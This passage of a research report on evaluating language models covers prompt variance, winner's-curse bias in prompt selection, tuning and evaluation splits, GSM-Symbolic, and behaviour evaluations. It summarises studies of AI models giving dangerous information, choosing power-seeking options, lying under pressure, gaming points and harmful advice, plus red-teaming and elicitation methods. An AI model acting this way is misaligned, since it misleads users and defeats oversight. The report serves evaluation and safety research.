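Some published recommendations count repeat runs of the same prompt, though they could be mistaken for numbers of variants. Two come from behaviour evaluations. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests. A single answer matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers did so for about 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a model's failure rate settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. The second number is larger partly because estimating a rate takes more answers than finding the more common answer.

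For capability evaluations, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recommends a pilot (64 runs in the paper) to measure how much scores vary between runs and calculate how many runs to do. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) suggests running 100 questions ten times each. More runs per question stop being worthwhile once the variance within questions, divided by the number of runs per question, is much smaller than the variance between questions.

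The table separates wordings from judges and repeat runs.

| Source | Task | Models | Recommended number | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | AILuminate (behaviour) | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two others | 3 wordings of the grading prompt, with 3 judges | Standard error 49% lower than with one of each |
| Messing | MMLU, 200 questions | Three models, about 84% accurate | All questions first, then up to 4 templates | About half the error of one template at large budgets |
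| Maia Polo and colleagues | MMLU | 15 open models from around 2024 | 100 templates, each on a few cases, for the cost of about 2 full runs | Percentiles of the score distribution, errors shown in charts |
| Lior and colleagues | MMLU, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three others | No fixed number; calculated from 100 variants | Average within 1 point, with 90% probability |
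| Anand | MT-Bench, 30 cases | 14 models from 2024 to 2026 | 5 current judges (not wordings) | Reliability of 0.8 |
| *The Instability of Safety* | Refusals (behaviour) | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 repeat runs (not wordings) | 95% agreement with the majority of 20 |

These numbers may not apply to other evaluations. The number of wordings needed depends on how much scores vary between them, which depends on the model, the task and the scoring. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many wordings. The number also depends on the claim, since three wordings may be enough to estimate an average but give almost no information about the 5th percentile. More wordings also help little while another source of error is much larger, as the questions were for MMLU and the judges for AILuminate.

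Planning from a pilot transfers more easily, and the pilot can be fairly small. In another experiment, Messing found that a pilot led to the same broad advice as a full run eight times as large.

All these methods, however, take the pool of prompts as given. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that PromptEval still requires choosing a set of templates, in place of a single one. Lior and colleagues treat all acceptable variants as equally likely, though real users write some kinds of request far more often than others. A pool can also be too broad, as Messing's fifth MMLU template showed. An estimate within 1 point of a pool's average can still be far from the average for the people who will use the model. If the pool for the database example contains only tidy requests like wordings 1 and 2, running more of them won't show how a model handles hurried messages like wording 3.

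## Claims about the best and the worst prompt

Even with a suitable pool of prompts, an evaluator must decide whether to report how a model typically performs, what it can do when prompted well, or how badly it can fail. The methods of Messing and of Lior and colleagues estimate averages, so they support claims about typical performance. The highest and lowest scores need separate treatment because the gap between them widens as the evaluator tries more wordings.

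### Which score suits which user

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice of statistic should depend on who will use the result. Their maximum performance, MaxP, is a model's score under its best instruction template. It suits a company that builds one product around a model, because the company's engineers choose the template once and every user's text goes into it. Average performance, AvgP, is the mean over all the templates, and they think developers should report it when they present a new model. For somebody choosing a model for many tasks, such as a chatbot with prompts that users can see, they propose a combined performance score:

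$$\text{CPS} = \text{MaxP} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP})\bigr)$$

The factor in brackets, which they call saturation, is close to 1 when an average template does almost as well as the best one.

The statistics can favour different models. In a test of finding rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a MaxP of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's combined score is 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57. An engineer who can find Falcon's good template should prefer Falcon, while a company whose customers write their own requests should prefer the hypothetical model. The combined score is harder to interpret than the two numbers it comes from, because it isn't a success rate that any user would see. None of these statistics describes the worst template.

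### The best score rises with the search

Suppose a model's true scores across wordings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected score of the best of K randomly chosen wordings is

$$60 + 4\,\kappa_K$$

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The best wording therefore scores about 64.7% if the evaluator tries 5, 66.2% with 10 and 70.0% with 100, although the model is the same each time. A statement such as "the model reaches 70% when well prompted" means little without the number of prompts behind it.

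How many prompts an evaluator should try depends on whose use of the model they want to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) points out that malicious users differ in their prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. An amateur might try five wordings, while a well-funded group might try thousands, give the model tools or have several copies criticise each other's answers. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training would have.

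A best-prompt score is also only a lower bound on what the model could do. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models long after release. If an evaluator tries 100 wordings and none of them works, the model may still have the ability.

### Why the winning score is too high

The calculation above used each wording's true score. In practice the evaluator estimates that score from a limited number of cases, and the wording with the highest estimate usually scored well partly by chance.

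The prompt with the highest measured score can appear better than the others even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true score of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 50 cases. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. The expected maximum of twenty draws is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top prompt should score about 73%. The evaluator would report a 13-point gain over the average prompt that was due entirely to chance.

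Usually some prompts really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, but its formula applies equally to a list of prompts. On fresh cases, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. With a true standard deviation of 4 points and 50 separate cases per prompt, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(16 + 48) = 8 points, and h² is 16/64, or a quarter.

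| Prompts tried | True score of the best prompt | Measured score of the winner | True score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.7% | 69.3% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 74.9% | 63.7% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 80.1% | 65.0% |

Going from 5 prompts to 100 raises the chosen prompt's true score by 2.7 points but its measured score by 10.8. Using more cases per prompt makes it easier to pick a good prompt and brings the measured score closer to the true one. With 20 prompts and 500 cases each, the chosen prompt's true score would be about 66.5% and its measured score about 68.5%.

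Most evaluators run every prompt on the same cases. This also reduces the error, because the difficulty of the cases cancels out of the comparison. In the example with twenty equally good prompts, if three quarters of the sampling variance came from the shared cases, the expected top score would fall from 73% to about 66.5%. But the shared cases may be easier or harder than other cases, so sharing them improves the choice of prompt more than the estimate of its score.

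The problem can also arise without a long list of candidates. Suppose an engineer edits one prompt by hand and keeps an edit only if the score goes up. If an edit truly lowers the score by 4 points, and the change is measured with a standard error of 4 points, the engineer will keep it about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain will average about 2 points, even though the edit made the prompt worse.

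### Separate cases for tuning and reporting

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of cases and report its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the winner in the example with twenty equal prompts would average 60% on new cases.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that splitting off the tuning cases keeps the selection of the prompt from inflating the final estimate. This inflation occurs whether or not the model learns anything from those cases, so the split is needed even when only the prompt changes.

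The AI Security Institute's protocol asks its researchers to establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot and prevent information from the test cases leaking into the tuning. They also record attempts that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives starting proportions for three sets with no case in common:

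- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 cases, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the cases, for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the cases, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

According to the guide, reusing the same data for tuning and reporting is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide also presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute size of a set matters more than its share of the data.

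The split makes the reported score less precise. In a benchmark of 500 cases, an evaluation set of 20–30% contains 100 to 150 cases, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the full benchmark. If the evaluator is only comparing ten prompts, a smaller tuning set and a larger evaluation set may be better.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes SIREN, which makes fuller use of a small benchmark by splitting it repeatedly and scoring the selected prompts on the cases left out each time. In a comparison at four budgets, its average error stayed between −0.09 and −0.03 percentage points. PromptEval, which estimates quantiles over a fixed pool and wasn't designed to correct for selection, underestimated performance when it had few answers and overestimated it when it had many. SIREN's estimate applies to the whole procedure of searching for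 and selecting a prompt, so it doesn't guarantee the score of the one prompt a company finally uses.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend fresh cases for anyone using MaxP, though their own search for the best templates for OpenAI models shows how easily selection can bias a score. They ran all of the roughly 175 templates for a task on 10 cases, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the remaining cases, then chose the top scorer. This saves a lot of money, but if the last round both picks the winner and supplies its score, the reported maximum will be somewhat too high.

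### One prompt for all models, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to compare models under one shared prompt or under the prompt that suits each model best. Sharing a prompt takes little work and prevents an evaluator from favouring a model by tuning its prompt more than the others'. In the earlier example, a model tested with the best of 100 prompts would score more than 5 points higher than an identical model tested with the best of 5.

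But a shared prompt can also favour one model, as it did with the two Flan-T5 models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a more extreme result from *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which compared six embedding models on eleven datasets. An evaluator could put any of the six first by choosing the prompts adversarially.

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue for tuning the prompt to each model before ranking the models. A company will tune the prompt for whichever model it buys, they say, so a ranking under an untuned prompt may lead it to buy the wrong one. They tested five models from 2024, which they don't name, on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. A program rewrote the instructions for each model, with GPT-4o suggesting changes, and kept a rewrite only if the model scored higher with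 it on separate validation cases.

Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after averaged 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. This corresponds to about four of the ten pairs of models changing order. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimisation only once, so it is unclear how much of this reshuffling a second run would reproduce. On OpenbookQA, where tau was slightly negative, the models already did very well, so small and possibly accidental differences could reorder them. The study also included no models trained to reason before answering.

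In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on seven benchmarks with the standard HELM prompt and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives used automatic optimisers to search for good solved examples, and one of these also searched for better instructions. Both optimisers used only data outside the test set. Taking each model's best prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points on average and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks.

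But most of that improvement came from simply asking the models to reason step by step. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the HELM prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimisers. The reasoning prompt also reproduced the most notable reversals without any tuning for individual models:

| Benchmark and models | HELM prompt | Step-by-step prompt for both | Best prompt for each |
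|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

MedCalc-Bench tests calculations from patients' notes. Claude gained 14 points there when the prompt let it reason before answering, while o3-mini, which does so anyway, gained almost nothing. The HELM prompt had mostly lowered the scores of models that don't reason unprompted. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points over o3-mini is much smaller than the margin of error, so the two models are best treated as tied. Aali and colleagues also picked each "best" prompt by its test score, which makes such narrow leads even less reliable.

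This evidence favours a compromise in which the evaluator first corrects a shared prompt that puts some models at a disadvantage, then tunes further only if the claim requires it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes the similar position that scoring should be the same for every model, but that whether the prompts should be the same depends on the evaluation's purpose. If each model gets its own prompt, a fair comparison also needs equal budgets for prompt search and a separate evaluation set.

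Sometimes the intended use determines which prompt condition's results are relevant. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tests how well models recommend what a student should learn next. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy under one prompt condition, while three other models got every answer right under another. These conditions differ in how much information the model receives, so they are different cases rather than rewordings. A school whose software already tells the model which topics depend on which should use the results for the condition that includes this information, even if the models rank differently under the others.

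### How many prompts it takes to find a bad one

For claims about failure, the evaluator needs the low end of the score distribution. The minimum score keeps falling as the evaluator tries more prompts, just as the maximum keeps rising. A percentile is easier to interpret because it refers to a fixed share of the population, such as the worst 5% of wordings.

Each randomly drawn wording has a 95% chance of missing the worst 5%. The chance that n wordings all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59:

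$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The same calculation for the worst 1% gives 299.

Even then, the evaluator knows only that the sample probably includes a bad wording. Identifying it takes enough cases per wording, because chance distorts the lowest score as well as the highest. If twenty prompts all had a true score of 60% and each was tested on 50 separate cases, the lowest observed score would average about 47%. A low score may therefore be due to chance, and the evaluator should rerun the lowest-scoring prompts on new cases before reporting a bad wording.

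The worst 1% of prompts is far too coarse a measure for dangerous failures. If about 3,000 random prompts produce no failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 prompt in 1,000 causes one. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get further by extrapolating. They evaluate model behaviour, specifically whether a model gives out dangerous information or chooses harmful actions. Their "queries" also mix rewordings of the same request with different requests, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

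A standard test records whether a query produced the unwanted output. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that it will, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that looks safe in one run may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the output. An evaluator can therefore measure risk before any failure has occurred, and use the riskiest queries in a small sample to learn about the even riskier ones in a larger sample.

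They found that the highest probabilities often follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that the evaluator estimates from the data. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

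For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Making the sample ten times larger has multiplied the exponent by three quarters. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 0.6% (10⁻²·²⁵), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2% (10⁻¹·⁶⁹).

Failures can also accumulate without any single query being very risky. The chance of at least one failure when each query runs once is

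$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, this comes to 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using two Claude models and their base versions, they took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

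The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. One unusual data point can badly distort a forecast made from ten.

Most of these tests also measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, as a stand-in for a dangerous answer. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate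 when they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose options such as seeking power, although those tests used multiple-choice questions.

The longest extrapolation they checked covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. They expect the line to continue that far but haven't tested it. They drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their requests after seeing the model refuse.

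An evaluator can instead search for the worst prompt directly, using a program that optimises the text until the model fails. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures so contrived that no user would trigger them, and may miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

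## Experiments that change the case and keep the scenario

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't separate the effect of the case from the effect of its wording. To measure how much the case matters, researchers keep the scenario and write new cases for it. In the database example, they would keep the beginner whose query returns the wrong rows and change the table, the query or the fault. The correct answer usually changes too, so somebody has to work it out again for every new case, although a program can do this for arithmetic.

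### Fifty versions of one arithmetic problem

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turns 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. These differ from the prompt templates of earlier sections because filling one in produces a new case. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. Its variables could be the two rates, the minute at which the price drops and the length of the call. An annotator gives each variable a range and adds conditions, for example that a division must leave no remainder. A program then draws values and computes the answer. The ranges and conditions serve the same purpose as a logical scenario in automated driving.

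Programs checked that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer. People read ten random versions of each problem and later reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of the 100 problems and made 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, usually with eight solved examples in the prompt. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored around 15 points higher. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's scores on the new sets. The drop from the original questions to the new sets was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B and larger for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

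Changing the names of people, foods and places affected the scores less than changing the numbers did. When only the names changed, the original score was close to the middle of the new scores. Changing a name is similar to rewording the problem, because the steps and the answer stay the same, while changing the numbers requires a new calculation.

Other versions added clauses. If the phone call gets a third, cheaper rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer falls from $31 to $24. If bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it falls to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and faster as the clauses accumulated. If every step had the same chance of success, each extra step would reduce accuracy slightly less than the one before, so the faster decline needs some explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. A simpler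 possibility is that the later clauses add more work. The researchers acknowledge that one clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The discount requires comparing the bill with $10 as well as calculating a percentage.

Performance dropped most when questions included clauses that should make no difference. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's performance fell by more than 65% on such questions, and o1-preview's also fell considerably. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, usually didn't help.

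The added clause about small kiwis doesn't change the answer, but it makes a new case because the solver now has to recognise that the clause is irrelevant. People who write word problems rarely mention irrelevant details, so a solver has some reason to use the clause. That might excuse mistakes on an ambiguous problem, but this one is unambiguous because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### How much of the spread is chance

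Mirzadeh and colleagues consider the variation between the 50 sets unwarranted, since every set requires the same reasoning. But with only 100 questions per set, chance alone would produce a wide spread in scores. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score on one set then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average and the worst about as far below, a gap of about 18 points. The gap is smaller if the model finds some problems consistently easier than others. If these differences account for 0.06 of the total variance of 0.16, the expected gap is about 14 points.

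The reported gaps of 12 to 15 points are therefore roughly what a model with a steady error rate would produce. They show that the errors aren't confined to particular problems, because a model that always failed the same 20 problems and solved the other 80 would score 80% on every set. But the scores of a pupil who understands the method and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would also vary from set to set, so the gaps alone don't show a lack of understanding.

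The drop from the original questions to the new ones is a separate matter. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models and fitted a mixed model to each one's answers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t$$

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is the difficulty shared by all versions of problem *t*. The coefficient β₁ measures whether the new versions are harder. Długosz and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by redrawing the 100 problems at random 2,000 times. This treats the problems as a random factor, as Clark asked psychologists to do.

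The change in accuracy was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much rarer than the original paper implied. This is a fair criticism of a claim about language models in general, but 8 significant results are still far more than the one false positive expected from 20 tests at the 5% level.

The other 12 results do not rule out a drop for those models. Each model answered the 100 original questions only once. In the illustration above, this gives the original score a standard error of about 3.2 points for these particular problems, so a drop would have to be about 6 points to count as significant. The 5,000 new questions barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 original answers. An evaluator who wanted to detect smaller drops would need more original problems.

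### Larger numbers and other prompts

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to the original ones and reported no significant increase. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding the base-10 logarithms of all the integers written as digits in a question. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 scores 1.64 + 1.76, or 3.4, and multiplying both numbers by ten raises the score to 5.4.

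When they added this measure to the regression for the eight models with a significant change, the difference between original and new questions was no longer significant for four of them. Mistakes with long numbers should count against a model if the evaluation is meant to measure whether it gets word problems right, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can set up a calculation.

The effect of changing the case also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight solved examples in four other formats, two in plain language and two in Python code. For five of the eight models, the difference between original and new questions was no longer significant in any of the four. For the small model phi-2, the difference remained in both plain-language formats but disappeared in both code formats, where the computer does the arithmetic. This result suggests that phi-2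 mostly had trouble with the arithmetic.

A difference in accuracy can also disappear because the model does poorly with a prompt format. In the plain-language formats, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply and many of its answers were empty, so its accuracy had less room to fall on the new questions. An evaluator who tries several prompts should check the scores as well as the difference between them.

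These experiments don't show how much accuracy newer models lose when the case changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models available in 2024, and Długosz and colleagues used open models from the same list, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They caution that their findings may not apply to the strongest current models. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, so a useful test of a current model would probably need to apply the same method to harder problems.

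### Functional variants of MATH

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, M B Srivastava and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to MATH, a set of competition problems. They rewrote part of it as functions that can produce new versions of each problem, and published three sets of versions, which they call snapshots. Their reasoning gap is the drop in accuracy from the fixed problems to the new versions, as a percentage of accuracy on the fixed problems. If a model's accuracy fell from 50% to 20%, the gap would be 60%.

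The gaps ranged from 58% to 80% among models that did well on the fixed benchmarks. They argue that a model that reasons properly should have no gap. They add that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the case from the effect of the prompt either.

These figures are hard to compare with the smaller drops in *GSM-Symbolic*. Competition problems are harder, and new numbers can make one much harder still, for example by turning a neat factorisation into a messy one. The scores also depend on whether a model must solve every version of a problem, which measures reliability, or is graded on its average over versions, which measures typical accuracy. A model with a 70% chance of solving each version would score about 34% (0.7³) if it had to solve all three and its errors were independent.

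As with the paraphrased questions from ARC, either memorisation or harder new versions could explain a gap in these experiments. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could run the same comparison on original problems written after the model's training finished. The model can't have memorised those, so any remaining gap would suggest a difference in difficulty.

### From a description of behaviour to a conversation

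The mathematics experiments start with a finished problem, whereas evaluators of behaviour often start with no more than a sentence about what a model might do and have another language model write the situations. Bloom, an open-source program that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates this process.

In Bloom's understanding stage, a language model analyses the description of the behaviour and writes background for the evaluation. In the ideation stage, it writes varied scenario descriptions. An auditor, usually another language model, then plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. Finally, a judge reads the transcript and scores the extent to which the behaviour occurred.

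For example, *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studies whether AI assistants absorb traits from human characters, used the description that the assistant may give harmful advice in safety-critical situations after a rude message. Bloom turned this into 12 "scenario seeds", including adjusting an insulin dose, choosing an adhesive for bathroom tiles and speeding up a query in Postgres, a database program. The auditor received a seed, revealed the facts over several turns and asked natural follow-up questions. It wasn't told which behaviour the evaluation was testing for, which made it less likely to steer the conversation towards that behaviour. For every model, each seed led to 60 polite conversations and 60 with one rude turn, or 720 in each condition.

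A seed is still an abstract description, because the auditor decides what to write and adapts it to the model's replies. Two conversations from the same seed can differ in wording, the order of the facts and what the model said earlier. The spread of results within a seed therefore combines variation between cases, wordings and repeat runs, and an evaluator can't separate these sources without replaying some of the conversations word for word.

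The 720 conversations also come from only 12 seeds. With the variance components invented for the 1,000-call example, treating the conversations as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points, while accounting for their shared seeds gives 6.0 points. Comparing polite and rude users on the same seeds is more precise but still provides only 12 examples of how rudeness affects advice.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) adapted Bloom and fixed more of the case in advance. It has 15 scenarios per behaviour, each with a description, standing instructions for the model and a list of the tools the model can use. After a conversation, a language model proposes changes to one element of it. Some changes are meant to move the judge's score across the midpoint of the scale, and others are meant to leave it on the same side.

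These experiments are an efficient way to find details that matter, but the change in score doesn't show whether a changed detail creates a new case. The score would jump just as much if the model reacted to an irrelevant detail as if it reacted correctly to an important one, so somebody still has to judge whether the detail should have mattered.

### 904 scenarios and the people who rated them

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), the largest of these behaviour evaluations, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden generated some of the scenarios with Bloom's understanding and ideation stages and others with a second automated tool, Petri. They wrote the rest by hand from reported incidents and earlier attempts to make models misbehave. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario before it went into the set.

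A scenario here is more concrete than elsewhere in this report. It specifies the situation, the user's turns and what counts as good or bad behaviour. In one example, a user with a flawed business plan claims startup accelerator experience, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. Some turns appear only if the model has begun to back down, so models tested on the same scenario may not see the same text.

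To check realism, 100 people with experience of AI rated 100 of the scenarios, and each scenario received five ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.35 for clarity, 4.23 for the importance of handling the situation well, 4.17 for fit with the intended behaviour, 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score to deliberately hostile scenarios, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

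These ratings are better evidence than an evaluator's own impression, particularly the rating for fit, since a scenario can easily drift from the behaviour it is supposed to test. But each rating covers only one scenario. A hundred plausible conversations could be an unrepresentative sample if they leave out common kinds of request or repeat the same few situations.

The mix of scenarios affects the overall pass rate, which ranged from 42.8% (Mistral Large 3) to 90.0% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Of the 904 scenarios, 239 concern manipulation of users and only 75 concern robustness to hostile input, where Petrova and Burden found weaknesses in every family of models. If they had written as many scenarios about robustness as about manipulation, the pass rates would probably have been lower. There is no natural count of the ways a model can be dishonest, so the writers of a behaviour evaluation decide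 how much each topic counts when they choose how many scenarios to write about it.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave scores close to those of people on 50 transcripts (a correlation of 0.84, with 84% within one point). The judge and the people agreed much less on the specific faults, with an F1 of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's scores are therefore more dependable than its explanations, and an evaluator who wants to know which detail of a case caused a failure should read the transcript.

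### Predicting behaviour from a description or from the exact item

Bloom and *GSM-Symbolic* show how many cases can come from one starting point, but not how much a description reveals about the results. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this more directly by comparing predictions from an abstract description with predictions from the exact test material. Eight of its nine evaluations concern behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The ninth is the accuracy test on MMLU questions. It covers nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

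Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer in different MMLU subjects when the user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* scores a prediction method by the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are useless for telling high-rate conditions from low-rate ones.

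In the simplest method, the model reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many of 100 such situations it would act in the given way. In another, it reads the exact items and predicts how it would act in each. Both methods include a control question about capable AI agents in general instead of the model itself.

Another method replaces prediction with what is essentially a new evaluation built from the same description. GPT-5.5 reads the description and writes 25 new conversation scripts for each condition. The model under test goes through every script twice, and another model judges the results. In one version, GPT-5.5 also sees ten of the original items.

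| Basis for the prediction | Average of nine evaluations | MMLU accuracy (capability) | Giving way to the user | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, question about the model itself | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Description, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Exact items, question about the model itself | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Exact items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
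| New scripts written from the description | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| New scripts, with original items as examples | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Other models' measured rates on the original items | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Using the exact items improved predictions considerably, from 0.04 to 0.24 for questions about the model itself. Measurement noise keeps any method from reaching 1, but these predictions typically reached only about a quarter of the maximum that this noise allowed. Other models' rates on the same items were much better predictors (0.53 on average).

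To check whether the description was too vague, *Strangers to Themselves* added a full explanation of the test procedure, including what counted as the behaviour, but no items. For the six smaller models, this did not improve the predictions, and the correlation was 0.06 lower than with the description alone. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.24 higher than with the explanation, so the useful information came from the particular items rather than from knowing how the test worked.

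Another possible explanation is that a model takes the description to refer to different situations from the ones in the test. Its answer could then be accurate about those situations. If so, predictions from the description should match behaviour in the new scripts better than behaviour in the original test. They did for an evaluation of demographic bias (0.53 against 0.35), but they matched worse for a test in which models can earn points by choosing wrong answers (−0.02 against 0.18). A mismatch of situations therefore explains at most some of the failure.

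Language models made all these predictions, so the results don't measure how well a human expert would do with the same description. The correlations measure only how well a method ranks the conditions by rate. A method could rank them badly and still estimate the overall rate quite well.

### When new scripts miss what mattered

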